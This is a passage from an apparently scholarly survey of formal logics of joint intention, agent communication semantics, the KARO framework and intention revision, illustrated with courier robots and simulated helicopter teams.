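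Agents have a *joint intention* when they are jointly committed to having done an action together while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. Joint intention extends the joint persistent goal as individual intention extends the individual persistent goal. The need to maintain the mutual belief explains why people say "ready" at the start of a lift and "uh-huh" during a long explanation. A joint intention does not imply that each agent intends to do its part regardless of whether the others do theirs, because lifting one end of a piano alone is useless.

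### Plans that a group shares

A joint persistent goal does not include a method. Both couriers could be committed to the delivery while one pulls towards the left corridor and the other pushes towards the right. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, put the method at the centre. In their theory of SharedPlans, a group has a collaborative plan if three conditions hold:

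1. The members mutually believe in a recipe for the action, which may be incomplete.
2. Each member intends *that* the group do the action and *that* the others succeed in their parts.
3. There is an individual or a collaborative plan for each part.

The second condition needs a new attitude, intending *that* something happen. A courier can intend *to* lift only its own end, but it can intend *that* its partner lift the other end, and so avoid getting in the way. In Grosz and Kraus's main example, Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. They need to agree on a recipe only for the dessert, and Kate need not know Dan's recipe for the lasagna. But they cannot both use the same pan at the same time, so each must watch for such conflicts.

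Both theories build teamwork out of the attitudes of individuals, but they account for communication differently. In the first theory, the joint commitment itself requires a courier that finds the job finished or hopeless to tell the team. In a SharedPlan, as Tambe explains, the courier has to work out that the team's next step requires everyone to know. This takes more reasoning, but it also covers news that gives no reason to end the job, such as the width of a doorway ahead. Grosz and Kraus claim that their account is more general, which is fair for tasks with many parts and partly finished plans, but they had not proved their axioms sound and complete.

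### GRATE* and STEAM

Nicholas Jennings applied joint intentions to the management of an electricity transport network, where several programs had to diagnose faults from partial and imprecise data. His framework, joint responsibility, has two commitments, one to the goal and one to a common recipe. They are separate because the team should react differently when each fails. If the recipe stops working, the goal may still be worth pursuing with a different one. In his system GRATE*, an organizer agent notices that a task needs joint action, assembles the team and secures the members' commitment. Jennings compared teams using joint responsibility with selfish problem solvers and with groups whose cooperation emerged from individual behaviour. The teams using joint responsibility did significantly better when the situation became complex and changed quickly.

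Tambe's group programmed simulated helicopter pilots for military training, with hand-written coordination plans for each situation. In one exercise, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its report. After these failures, Tambe replaced the plans with STEAM, a set of general rules for teamwork written in Soar, an architecture for rule-based agents.

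| Part of the theory | What an agent does in STEAM |
|---|---|
| Mutual belief | It keeps its own copy of a "team state", which only team activities may change. |
| Entering the commitment | The leader broadcasts a request and repeats it until every member has confirmed. |
| Duty to share news | If it privately believes that a stopping condition holds, and the team state does not include this, it broadcasts the news before stopping. |

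The team state is a finite substitute for mutual belief, which has infinitely many levels. STEAM also goes beyond joint intentions. As in SharedPlans, the team agrees on each joint step as it goes along, and members can take over a failed member's role.

Constant reporting is burdensome, and dangerous near an enemy, so Tambe added a rule for when to speak. Let τ be the probability that the others do not already know the news, M the cost of acting out of step, and C the cost of a message. The expected cost of silence is τ × M, so an agent sends the message only if τ × M > C. In clear weather a pilot does not announce that the company has reached a waypoint, since everybody can see it. It does report tanks, because M is high if the others do not know about them. STEAM uses only rough values such as "low" and "high", and the designer sets the costs.

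The 283 general rules, first written for attack helicopters in teams of up to eight, carried over unchanged to transport missions with up to sixteen. A simulated football team of eleven reused 110 of them, about 38%, and finished third in its league at the 1997 RoboCup. Tambe also compared the standard helicopter team with a "cautious" one that always communicated and a "reckless" one that hardly did. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 or more times as many messages as the standard team, and with more than six attack helicopters its simulation no longer ran in real time. The reckless attack team got stuck on the way to the battle position. But in one transport scenario, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages and went wrong only when Tambe delayed the transports.

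These figures measure the rule about when to speak. The evidence for the joint commitments themselves is a before-and-after comparison by the system's designer, who reported that almost all the earlier failures disappeared in benchmark runs but gave no failure rates. It is still good evidence on one point, because the commander that flew home alone did exactly what the theory predicts of an agent with only a private goal, and adding the duty to share news prevented that failure.

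### The meaning of "inform"

If commitments oblige agents to communicate, their messages need definite meanings, especially when different companies build the agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, standardized a language for such messages, with a semantics from the same family of logics. Sadek, who had loosened Cohen and Levesque's realism condition, developed a language called ARCOL with his colleagues at France Télécom, and *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* offered it for standardization.

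FIPA (2002) defines each type of message by a feasibility precondition, which must hold for the sender to perform the act, and a rational effect, which is what the sender aims to achieve. For a sender s that informs a receiver r of p, they are:

- *Feasibility precondition:* BEL(s, p) ∧ ¬BEL(s, BELIF(r, p) ∨ UNCIF(r, p))
- *Rational effect:* BEL(r, p)

BELIF(r, p) means that r believes p or believes ¬p, and UNCIF(r, p) means that r leans toward p or ¬p without being sure. So the sender must believe p and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender does not have to check whether the receiver has one. If the sender thinks the receiver believes ¬p, the right act is "disconfirm".

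Suppose the front courier informs the rear courier that room B is sealed. The rear courier may conclude that its partner believes this and wants it to believe the same. Whether it does depends on how much it trusts its partner, so the sender aims for the rational effect but cannot guarantee it. Even if the message succeeds, the sender may not know that it did, so a single "inform" may not establish the mutual belief that a joint persistent goal requires.

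FIPA builds many other acts from this one. For example, an agent that "agrees" to a request informs the other agent that it intends to do the action once a certain condition holds. In Ira Smith and Philip Cohen's account, which STEAM uses, a request followed by a confirmation from every team member creates a joint persistent goal.

### Public commitments

An agent that implements one of FIPA's acts must follow its definition, but nobody outside the agent can check whether it does. Suppose a seller's program informs a buyer's program that a part is in stock. The buyer can see the message and perhaps inspect the warehouse, but cannot see whether the seller believed what it sent. Singh made this objection in 1998, and Michael Wooldridge argued in the same year that even access to the program may not settle the matter. A program in an ordinary language has variables and procedures, and somebody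 must first say which of them count as beliefs. In practice, programmers could ignore the question. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE, a platform for FIPA agents, did not explicitly take the semantics of messages into account.

The definition of "agree" has a problem besides verification. An agent that agrees to deliver a box reports that it intends to do so. If it drops the intention an hour later, the report was still true when made, and by the definition alone the agent has broken no promise.

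Singh and others proposed that a message should instead create a *social commitment*, a public relation between a debtor and a creditor. C(d, c, q, p) means that debtor d is committed to creditor c to bring about p if q holds. A courier who tells the dispatcher, "If you open the gate, I will deliver the box by noon," creates C(courier, dispatcher, *gateopen*, *deliveredbynoon*). When the gate opens, the commitment becomes unconditional. Delivery discharges it, and the dispatcher can release the courier from it. If noon passes without delivery or release, the courier has violated it. Anyone who sees these events can work out the status of the commitment, whatever the courier believed. An "inform" similarly commits the sender to the truth of its content.

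This approach can represent a broken commitment directly, which Cohen and Levesque's could not do for individuals or for teams. However, it does not explain why an agent sends a message or what the agent will do next. The content of some messages also remains hard to check. If a courier tells the dispatcher that it intends to return, the courier is publicly committed to the truth of that statement, but whether the statement is true still depends on the courier's private state.

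Those who preferred mental semantics replied that the definitions are specifications for designers, who can build an agent so that it sends "inform" only when its own database contains the sentence. They also argued that shared mental definitions show how acts fit together, for example why a confirmation completes a request, whereas a list of separately defined messages does not. They added that joint persistent goals already involve obligations to others, so a mental theory need not be purely private. In 2006 Benoit Gaudou, Andreas Herzig, Dominique Longin and Matthias Nickles proposed a compromise in which an "inform" publicly establishes that the sender holds p, whether or not the sender privately does.

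The replies succeed for a team with a single designer, such as Tambe's helicopters. They do not justify FIPA's semantics as a standard for agents built by different designers, because a buyer has no reason to assume that the seller's designer followed the specification. The compromise answers the objection, but only because it no longer requires the sender to actually have the belief.

### Recent work

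Philip Cohen continued to develop the mental approach for conversations with people. In 2023 he and Lucian Galescu described Eva, a dialogue system that infers what a user is trying to achieve, looks for obstacles and plans its own utterances to help. Eva explicitly records its own beliefs, goals and intentions and those it attributes to the user. Its rules for when to give up an intention come from the theory of persistent goals. Because Eva plans every utterance, it can explain why it asked a question. The objection about verification is weak here because the designers can inspect Eva's beliefs, although Eva's picture of the user's beliefs is still a guess.

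*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) models groups geometrically. A point represents one agent's individual commitments. A line joins two agents that are committed to each other, a filled triangle joins three, and larger groups need shapes of higher dimension. All these shapes are called simplices. The formula D_G p means "group G is jointly committed to p". It is true at a simplex X if X contains a point for every member of G and p is true at every simplex that shares those points with X.

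In their example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party, and Baldo accepts. If Carla declines in the group chat, a filled triangle joins all three, and her point represents a commitment to stay away. If she does not reply, only a line joins Alex and Baldo, and Carla has no joint commitment either way. If all three accept but only in separate conversations, three lines surround an empty triangle, because each pair has a joint commitment but the three together have none.

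The 1990 definition covers only two agents, so it cannot express this last difference. Tambe's version for whole teams can, since three people may share beliefs pairwise without sharing them as a group. The difference between declining and not replying is less of an advance, because the older logic can also state that a pair is committed neither to p nor to ¬p. In the new logic, the shape of the model also shows who is missing. The new logic has a complete set of axioms and a dynamic part, in which [α]p means that p holds after a group has made the commitments listed in α. It can therefore describe agents creating, changing and withdrawing commitments, whereas Levesque and colleagues define only when a commitment holds and when it may end.

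The new logic also leaves out much of what made the old one useful. It has no operator for belief, so it cannot express that one courier has learned something the other has not, or that the first ought to tell the second. Since every simplex that contains the group shares the group's points with itself, D_G p implies p. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana intend this, because they take joint commitment to mean that the members have arranged their choices so that p holds. In the 1990 sense, however, two couriers can be jointly committed to a delivery and still fail to make it.

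## Ability, opportunity and commitment in KARO (from 1994)

A courier committed to a delivery may be unable to make it because its gripper is broken or because the gatekeeper has closed the corridor. The logics of commitment described so far do not distinguish between these two obstacles. Bernd van Linder, Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer at Utrecht University developed a logic that does, called KARO for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. In KARO, ability is what the agent itself brings to an action, such as skill, strength and working parts, while opportunity is what the circumstances allow.

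KARO is based on dynamic logic because that logic names actions in its formulas and treats them as programs. Meyer (1999), in *Dynamic logic for reasoning about actions and agents*, recommends dynamic logic both for describing the effects of actions in the everyday world and for specifying artificial agents. Dynamic logic also makes it possible to distinguish an action from the goal it serves. Van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek, in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, object that Cohen and Levesque turn the intention to do something into the goal of having done it, although people usually act to achieve something else. In KARO, agents have wishes and goals about states and make commitments to actions.

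### Actions that change the agent's mind

The language has basic actions and four ways to build further ones: the test p?, the sequence a; b, the conditional "if p then a else b" and the loop "while p do a". Actions are deterministic, meaning they have at most one outcome. So ⟨a⟩p means that the agent has the opportunity to do a and p will be true afterwards. ABLE a means that the agent has the ability to do a.

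A model contains a set of states and a relation for KNOW, which satisfies S5. One function gives the outcome of each basic action in each state, and another gives the basic actions the agent is capable of in that state. The model represents motivation with a relation for wishes, a list of sentences the agent has chosen as goals, and an agenda of actions it is committed to.

In ordinary dynamic logic, an action leads from one state to another within a fixed model. This can represent carrying a parcel, but not looking down a corridor, which changes the courier's beliefs but not the corridor. Because the belief relation is part of the model, KARO actions lead from one model-state pair to another. Carrying the parcel changes the state, looking changes the belief relation, and making a commitment changes the agenda.

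Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, distinguish built-in knowledge from beliefs based on observation, communication and default assumptions. Suppose the gatekeeper has told the courier that the left corridor is open, but the courier sees that it is closed. In their account, the courier then discards every world in which the corridor is open. If none of the worlds that fitted what it was told remain, it resets its beliefs based on communication to match what it has seen.

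### Knowing that one can

The action *goleft* took the courier into the left corridor, where it might get stuck. Let *carryleft* be the action of carrying the parcel all the way through to room B, which has no outcome if the corridor is closed, and let *carryright* be the same for the right corridor. KARO then combines ability and opportunity in two steps:

- *Practical possibility:* PRACPOSS(a, p) = ABLE a ∧ ⟨a⟩p. The agent is able to do a, has the opportunity, and would bring about p.
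- *Can:* CAN(a, p) = KNOW PRACPOSS(a, p). The agent knows that this is so.

The table applies them to *carryleft* and *delivered*.

| Situation | Ability | Opportunity | Practical possibility | CAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper works, the left corridor is open, and the courier knows both. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gripper is broken. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The left corridor is closed. | Yes | No | No | No |
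| Everything is in order, but the courier has not looked. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the courier also considers a world possible in which the left corridor is closed, so it does not know that *carryleft* would work. For van der Hoek and colleagues, an agent's knowledge is what its designer gave it, and observation changes only its beliefs. If KNOW in the definition of CAN refers to this fixed knowledge, CAN stays false even after the courier sees that the corridor is open, when it should become true. It would be better to define CAN by observational belief, which, like knowledge, is always true in their logic.

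### Sequences, choices and loops

A model specifies abilities only for basic actions, so KARO needs rules for compound ones. An agent is able to do a; b if it is able to do a now and able to do b in the state after a. If a has no outcome, there is no such state, and Van Linder and colleagues count the agent as unable to do the sequence. When the left corridor is closed, for example, their courier is unable to do *carryleft*; *ring*, although it is able to do each action separately. Van der Hoek and colleagues made the opposite choice and called their agents optimistic. Their courier is able to carry the parcel through the closed corridor and then fly. Neither result describes ability well, but the choice does not affect CAN, which also requires the opportunity that is missing here.

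An agent is able to do a conditional action if it is able to do the branch that the facts select. A courier that cannot fly is therefore able to do "if *leftopen* then *carryleft* else *fly*" while the left corridor is open, and loses this ability when the gatekeeper closes the corridor. Ability here depends on circumstances, although KARO was supposed to keep the two separate.

Conditionals also cause a problem for CAN. The plan "if *leftopen* then *carryleft* else *carryright*" works in both worlds the courier considers possible, so the courier knows it would work, and CAN is true. But a courier that has not looked cannot follow this plan, because it does not know which way to turn. The definition is reasonable only if the courier can always find out whether the condition of a test is true. Otherwise, the test should be KNOW *leftopen*. An ignorant courier then goes right, which fails in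 one of the worlds, so CAN is correctly false.

An agent is able to do a loop if the loop ends after some number of rounds and the agent is able to do all of them. No agent is therefore able to patrol a building forever, since that loop never ends. The definition suits tasks that finish, such as delivering a package, better than ongoing ones such as guarding a building.

In Meyer and colleagues' 2015 version, the language also includes a + b, which means doing either a or b. An action can then have several outcomes, so ⟨a⟩p means only that a *might* bring about p. If the courier enters one of the corridors at random, it might succeed in either world, so CAN(*goleft* + *goright*, *delivered*) is true before it looks. For such actions, CAN should also require [a]p, which means that p holds after every outcome.

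### From wishes to possible intentions

WISH p is true if p holds in every state that the wish relation reaches. Agents therefore wish for all the logical consequences of their wishes. Van Linder and colleagues accept this because wishes are passive and do not yet influence what the agent does. They also want agents to be able to have contradictory wishes, but in this logic an agent that wishes for both p and ¬p wishes for everything, because its wish relation reaches no state.

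Goals are more selective. A sentence p is realisable, REAL p, if PRACPOSS(a₁; …; aₙ, p) is true for some finite sequence of basic actions. CHOSEN p means that the agent has put p on its list, and then

GOAL p = WISH p ∧ ¬p ∧ REAL p ∧ CHOSEN p.

An agent has p as a goal if it wishes for p, p is not yet true, the agent could bring p about, and it has selected p. The selected wishes form a list of sentences, so an agent need not have the consequences of its goals as goals. A dental patient can have the filling as a goal without having the pain as one. An agent can even have the goal p ∧ q without having the logically equivalent goal q ∧ p. It cannot have both p and ¬p as goals, because one of them is already true. But two goals can still be incompatible, since the agent only has to be able to achieve each one separately.

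The last definition connects actions to goals:

POSSINTEND(a, p) = CAN(a, p) ∧ KNOW GOAL p.

An agent possibly intends a for the sake of p if it knows that p is its goal and that it can achieve p by doing a. Before looking, the courier can know that delivery is realisable, because one of the two corridors will work, but it does not possibly intend to use either. After looking, it possibly intends to use the open one. Like Rao and Georgeff's strong realism, the definition excludes sensible gambles, such as going left because the left corridor is probably open.

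Van Linder and colleagues' definition of selecting a goal also has a technical fault. The action adds the sentence to the list only in the actual state, not in the others that the agent cannot tell apart from it. A courier that is uncertain about anything could therefore select a new goal without knowing that it had that goal, and could not form a possible intention. Updating the list in all of these states would fix this.

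### The agenda

A possible intention is an option. To take it up, the agent performs the action commit(a), which puts a on its agenda. Meyer, van der Hoek and van Linder (1999) devoted a journal article, *A Logical Approach to the Dynamics of Commitments*, to this part of the theory. The action uncommit(a) removes a again. Both have their own conditions of opportunity and ability:

| Action | Opportunity | Ability |
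|---|---|---|
| commit(a) | The agent possibly intends a for some goal. | Its agenda is empty. |
| uncommit(a) | It is committed to a. | It does not possibly intend a for any chosen goal. |

The condition on opportunity in the first row is a version of the practical syllogism, the pattern of reasoning that leads from a goal to an action. In the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's version, someone who intends an end and thinks they can't achieve it without a certain action intends that action. KARO instead uses actions that are *sufficient* for the goal. There may be several, so the agent gains only an opportunity to commit.

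The agenda changes as the agent works through it. If the courier commits to *grasp*; *carryleft*; *ring*, then after grasping the parcel it is committed to *carryleft*; *ring*. The commit action writes these agenda entries in advance, in every state along the planned course and every state the agent cannot distinguish from one of them, so an agent always knows its commitments.

The first main result is that an agent cannot abandon an action that it still has reason to do:

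POSSINTEND(a, p) → ¬ABLE uncommit(a).

1. Suppose that the agent possibly intends a for the sake of p. Then it knows that p is its goal.
2. What it knows is true, so p is its goal and is on its list of chosen sentences.
3. There is therefore a chosen goal for which it possibly intends a, and this removes its ability to uncommit.

Van Linder and colleagues describe this as a moral inability. The second result is that an agent can abandon an action it no longer knows to be practically possible:

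COMMITTED a ∧ ¬CAN(a, ⊤) → CAN(uncommit(a), ¬COMMITTED a).

1. If the agent does not know that it can do a at all, it does not know that it can achieve any goal by doing a. So it does not possibly intend a, and it is able to uncommit.
2. By axiom 5, it knows that it lacks this knowledge, so it also knows that it is able to uncommit.
3. It knows that it is committed to a. It therefore knows that it has the opportunity to uncommit, and that it would then no longer be committed.
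4. By the definition of CAN, it can uncommit.

This result releases some agents too early. Suppose the courier's gripper breaks without the courier noticing. The courier can no longer carry the parcel, so it cannot know that it can. By axiom 5, it knows that it does not know this, so it is free to give up before it notices the fault. Cohen and Levesque's courier stays committed until it *believes* that delivery is impossible, which is more sensible.

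In other respects the commitments are too rigid. An agent can have only one commitment at a time, so a courier on a delivery cannot also commit to recharging afterwards. An agent can commit only to a plan it knows will work, whereas Bratman's agents settle on an end and fill in the means later. If a much shorter route opens up, the courier cannot abandon the old one, because the old one would still achieve the goal.

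### Persistence without an infinite future

Cohen and Levesque, and Rao and Georgeff, describe persistence with formulas about the whole future. KARO instead gives a condition for whether an agent may drop its commitment now. Meyer and colleagues argue that this makes persistence "more computable". They add that the programming language GOAL matches Cohen and Levesque's logic almost perfectly, except that it cannot express persistence.

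Meyer and colleagues are right about an agent that has to decide while it is running. To learn whether it may uncommit, the courier must work out what its plan would achieve in each state it considers possible, and whether the goal is realisable there. In a finite model, it can do this by searching the states its actions can reach. But it cannot check whether it has a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense, since that depends on what it will do later. The advantage is much smaller for a designer who wants to verify the courier, because model checkers routinely handle "until" in finite models, and Meyer and colleagues give no complexity result for their own condition.

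KARO's condition is also easier to check, partly because it guarantees less. It prevents an agent from deliberately uncommitting, but a commitment can end in other ways. The wish relation and the list of chosen goals may differ from one state to the next, and no axiom requires them to persist. After the first step of its plan, the courier may no longer have the goal and can then drop the rest. Herzig and Lorini's axioms, which move the chosen worlds forward past each event, would fill this gap.

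The agenda has a similar problem, because the commit action makes entries only along the planned course. If the courier steps aside to let someone pass, it enters a state off this course, where its agenda may be empty. If so, the commitment has disappeared without any act of uncommitting. KARO also does not require an agent to do what is on its agenda. Van Linder and colleagues named the actual execution of actions as the main extension still to be made, so they have no theorem that a committed agent eventually succeeds.

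### Emotions

Meyer later used KARO to describe when emotions arise, following the psychologists Oatley and Jenkins. In their theory, happiness arises when a plan goes as expected, sadness when it does not, anger when the agent is frustrated in carrying it out, and fear when something threatens a state that the agent wants to maintain. For a plan a; b with goal p, the condition for sadness is

POSSINTEND(a; b, p) ∧ COMMITTED(a; b) ∧ BEL [a]q → [a]((BEL ¬q ∧ COMMITTED b) → SAD(b, p)).

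An agent is sad about the rest of its plan if it expected q to be true after the first part, then believes that q is false, and is still committed to the rest. For example, a courier meets this condition if it expected to be holding the parcel after *grasp*, finds that it is not, and is still committed to the rest of its plan.

The formula is too broad, because q can be anything the agent expects. A courier that expects a low battery and finds it nearly full would also count as sad. The formula is also too narrow in one respect, because a possible intention requires the agent to know that the plan leads to its goal. If actions are deterministic, the formula therefore applies only when the rest of the plan would still succeed. Fear needs an additional kind of goal, because a KARO goal must be currently false, while a fearful agent wants to maintain something that is already true.

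With Bas Steunebrink and Mehdi Dastani, Meyer also formalized a richer theory by Ortony, Clore and Collins, which covers 22 emotions. One theorem of this formalization is that when an agent does what it possibly intended, this triggers pride in the action, joy at the result and gratification at both. Meyer and his colleagues distinguish triggering an emotion from experiencing it, since an agent may not be aware that something has triggered an emotion.

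### Axioms and automated reasoning

Van Linder and colleagues prove that particular principles about wishes, goals and commitments are valid, but do not give a complete set of axioms for them. One principle about plans that Meyer and colleagues list is

CAN(a; b, p) ↔ CAN(a, PRACPOSS(b, p)).

An agent can achieve p by a; b exactly when it can use a to reach a state where it is practically possible to achieve p by b. Once in that state, the agent need not know that b will work.

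The agenda also required restricting the models so that, among the states an agent cannot tell apart, at most one may result from one of its own basic actions. Without this restriction, the same state could receive two different agendas. But suppose the courier does not know which corridor is open and takes one step forward. The step leads to a different state in each of the two worlds, and the restriction requires that the courier can tell these states apart, even if the step revealed nothing about the corridors.

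Work on automated reasoning for KARO has mostly focused on a core that combines dynamic logic with knowledge, wishes and ability. Researchers translated this core into first-order logic, and into a logic of branching time and knowledge, to use existing proof methods. Koen Hindriks and Meyer later connected KARO to agent programs by treating it as a logic of programs.

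## Revising and refining intentions (from 2007)

KARO and the earlier logics state when an agent may drop a single intention, but not what should then happen to the rest of its plan. If a courier with three errands learns that it can no longer do two of them together, a rule about single goals does not determine which to give up. These logics also don't explain how a coarse intention, such as going to Paris in spring, becomes a specific one, such as taking a particular train, although Bratman's partial plans depend on such refinement. As late as 2017, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues found in *BDI logics for BDI architectures* that few formal approaches dealt with revision and that there was no agreed logic of intention.

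In *Towards a theory of intention revision* (2007), Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge say that intention revision has been neglected partly because intentions depend too closely on beliefs for their revision to be studied alone. Their model therefore represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately, and adds a component for practical reasoning. It distinguishes strong beliefs, which do not depend on what the agent intends, from weak beliefs, which assume that the agent will carry out its intentions. Its procedures revise beliefs and intentions together. They update beliefs first, because the agent needs current beliefs to check its intentions. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, describe this approach as essentially algorithmic. An algorithm gives one way to revise a plan but does not specify which other ways would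 also be rational.

### Two databases for a planner

In 2009 Yoav Shoham proposed treating intention revision as database management. A planner decides what to do, one database holds the agent's beliefs, and another holds its intentions. The two databases must stay consistent with each other as new entries arrive from the planner and the outside world. Shoham's proposal was largely informal. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) gives a full formal version.

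Under the proposal, if an agent intends an action, it weakly believes that the action's results will follow. It does not have to believe that the preconditions will hold, as long as it does not believe that they will fail. A courier can therefore intend to use the left corridor tomorrow without knowing whether it will be open. In KARO, the courier could commit only to a plan it knew would work.

Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham published the first formalization in 2010. They required a possible course of events in which the preconditions of all the intended actions hold. Van Zee and colleagues, including Icard and Pacuit, later explained that this condition is too weak, because the agent need not perform any of the intended actions in that course of events. Suppose a courier robot has enough charge for one trip but intends to make one at 9:00 and another at 10:00. It meets the condition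 because it would have enough charge at both times if it stood still all morning, but it cannot make both trips.

Shoham also worked with Jacob Banks and Dan Ariely to develop his ideas into Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015. Shoham sees a direct link between his 2009 paper and the company's success. This is a founder's own account, and he credits the general idea of scheduling intentions rather than any theorem about them.

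### Dated intentions

For van Zee and colleagues, an intention is a pair (a, t) of an action and the time at which the agent will do it. An agent can have at most one intention for each time. Their models are branching trees in which every step is an action with a single outcome. DO(a, t) means that the agent does a at t, and PRE(a, b; t) means that the preconditions hold for doing a at t and b immediately afterwards. The logic needs preconditions for whole sequences because a courier, for example, may have enough charge for either of two trips but not for both.

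Strong beliefs concern the tree as a whole, that is, what is possible and what is inevitable. Weak beliefs are whatever follows when the intended actions are added:

WEAK(SB, I) = everything that follows from SB together with DO(a, t) for each intention (a, t) in I.

Here SB is the set of strong beliefs and I is the set of intentions. The two are *coherent* if the strong beliefs allow a course of events in which the preconditions hold for the whole intended sequence. If the sequence has gaps, any actions may fill them.

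Awkwardly, this freedom lets an agent weakly believe that it will do something forbidden. For example, a household robot called Bobby can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both, yet it intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2. These intentions are coherent if Bobby could rob a bank at time 1, and Bobby may then weakly believe that it will. Van Zee and colleagues, who give this example, suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank, or removing robbery from its available actions, but both remedies represent a forbidden action as impossible.

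The treatment of preconditions is also questionable. In this logic they are sufficient but not necessary for an action to be possible, so in some models a courier passes through a corridor even though the precondition for doing so does not hold. This allows the agent to believe that it will act without believing that the precondition holds. But someone who expects to travel to Paris by train tomorrow should conclude that she will get a ticket. Van Zee and colleagues raise this question themselves and compare it to the linguistic problem of presupposition, which has no settled solution.

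### Which intentions survive

The rules for revision extend AGM, a theory of belief change that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Its postulates require an agent to accept new information, remain consistent if it can, and give up no more beliefs than necessary. Van Zee and Doder (2016) report in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* that Shoham himself called the database view a generalization of AGM.

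In the 2020 version, the agent revises its strong beliefs first and then its intentions. Its intentions cannot influence its strong beliefs, which prevents wishful thinking. Five postulates govern the second step, in which the agent may also receive a new intention:

- **P1.** The resulting intentions are coherent with the revised beliefs.
- **P2.** If the new intention is coherent on its own, the agent adopts it, even if it has to give up all the old ones.
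- **P3.** If the agent can add the new intention and keep all the old ones, it does so.
- **P4.** The result contains nothing except old intentions and the new one.
- **P5.** The agent could not keep any more of these intentions and remain coherent.

Suppose the courier intends to deliver a parcel to room B at 9:00, deliver another to room C at 10:00, and recharge at 11:00. It then learns that its battery has enough charge for only one delivery, but it still believes it could recharge after either. It has no new intention to add, so P2 has no effect, and the courier has eight sets of intentions to consider.

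| Intentions kept | Coherent? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, recharge | No | No, by P1 |
| B, C | No | No, by P1 |
| B, recharge | Yes | Yes |
| C, recharge | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No, by P5: it could also recharge |
| C | Yes | No, by P5: it could also recharge |
| Recharge | Yes | No, by P5: it could also make a delivery |
| None | Yes | No, by P5 |

The postulates allow either of two options. Van Zee and colleagues construct one operator that goes through the old intentions in chronological order and keeps each one that fits, so this courier would deliver to room B. The rule is simple, but it would drop a delivery of urgent medicine at 10:00 to keep a routine parcel delivery at 9:00.

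The outcome can also depend on whether news arrives all at once or in pieces. Suppose the courier learns about its battery and, at the same moment, is told to escort a visitor at 10:00, which takes little charge. The escort replaces the delivery to room C, and the courier keeps the delivery to room B and the recharge. If the instruction arrives a minute after the battery news, the courier may already have given up room B in favour of room C. It then gives up room C for the escort and makes no delivery, because P4 does not let it recover an intention it has dropped.

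P4 also rules out the most sensible repair, recharging at 11:00 and delivering to room C at noon. The noon delivery is a different intention from the 10:00 one, so the planner has to propose it. Van Zee and colleagues begin their paper with faulty versions of Bobby. One abandons each task for the latest order, and another can schedule tasks but not reschedule them. Yet under their own postulates, the latest order takes priority in every conflict and nothing is rescheduled. This is defensible for a database, but much of what makes revision rational then happens in the planner, which the theory leaves out.

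The main result is a representation theorem. A revision operator satisfies all the postulates exactly when it can be represented by a plausibility ranking of models and a selection function for intentions. After learning something, the agent believes what holds in the most plausible models where the new information is true, and the selection function determines which intentions survive. The ranking must give all paths through the same tree the same rank, so the path the agent plans to take cannot affect its beliefs about its options. The theorem is informative about beliefs because it shows that the postulates amount to minimal change, but it adds little about intentions, since the five conditions on the selection function restate P1 to P5.

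### Benefit and least change

Grant and colleagues give the agent a reason to prefer one set of intentions to another. Their model contains beliefs, desires, intentions, a value for each set of desires and a cost for sets of actions. An intention pairs an action with the result it should achieve. There are five conditions of rationality:

1. The beliefs are consistent.
2. The agent believes that it can execute each intended action.
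3. Its goals are consistent with one another.
4. It does not already believe that any of its goals is true.
5. No other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a greater benefit, meaning the value of the desires it would satisfy minus the cost of its actions.

In their example, an agent in Paris wants to visit a colleague in London. It plans to take a taxi to the airport, eat a good meal there and fly. This plan has a value of 1,100 and a cost of 590, for a benefit of 510. Taking the bus and eating a takeaway meal instead would have a value of 1,035 and a cost of 540, for a benefit of 495. If the colleague turns out not to be in London, the agent drops the desire to go there, along with the flight and the airport meal, and eats at home. By the example's figures, eating at home has a value of 35 and a cost of 20, for a benefit of 15, whereas taking a taxi to the airport just for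 the meal would have a value of 70 and a cost of 90.

After any change, the agent finds the sets of intentions with the greatest benefit and chooses the one that differs least from its old set, so stability matters only when several sets tie. If the taxi fare rose by 16, the agent would have to change both its transport and its meal for one more unit of benefit, whereas Bratman's agents would usually keep the old plan.

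The model also handles the courier's case badly. Grant and colleagues assume that no intended action affects the precondition of another, but the first delivery drains the battery that the second one needs. If the courier just adds the belief that it cannot make both deliveries, it may still keep both goals, because Condition 3 compares the goals only with one another. When it calculates their value, it revises its beliefs by both goals, which removes the new belief, and it counts both deliveries as successes. The designer has to give the pair of deliveries an infinite cost instead, as the example does for taking both a taxi and a bus. The courier then correctly chooses the more valuable delivery.

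### Beliefs that rest on intentions

The approaches differ on whether an agent must keep its weak beliefs separate from its other beliefs. Suppose the courier stores "the parcel will be in room B by 10:00" among its ordinary beliefs because it intends to take the parcel there. Its planner may conclude that the parcel needs no further attention and delete the plan, as Little Nell's rescuer did. And if the courier drops the delivery for another reason, nothing marks this belief as one it should also give up.

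Van Zee and colleagues avoid both problems by storing only strong beliefs and calculating the weak ones from them. A planner needs the strong beliefs to identify which goals still lack a plan, and the weak ones to build on what it has already planned, for example to schedule cooking after shopping.

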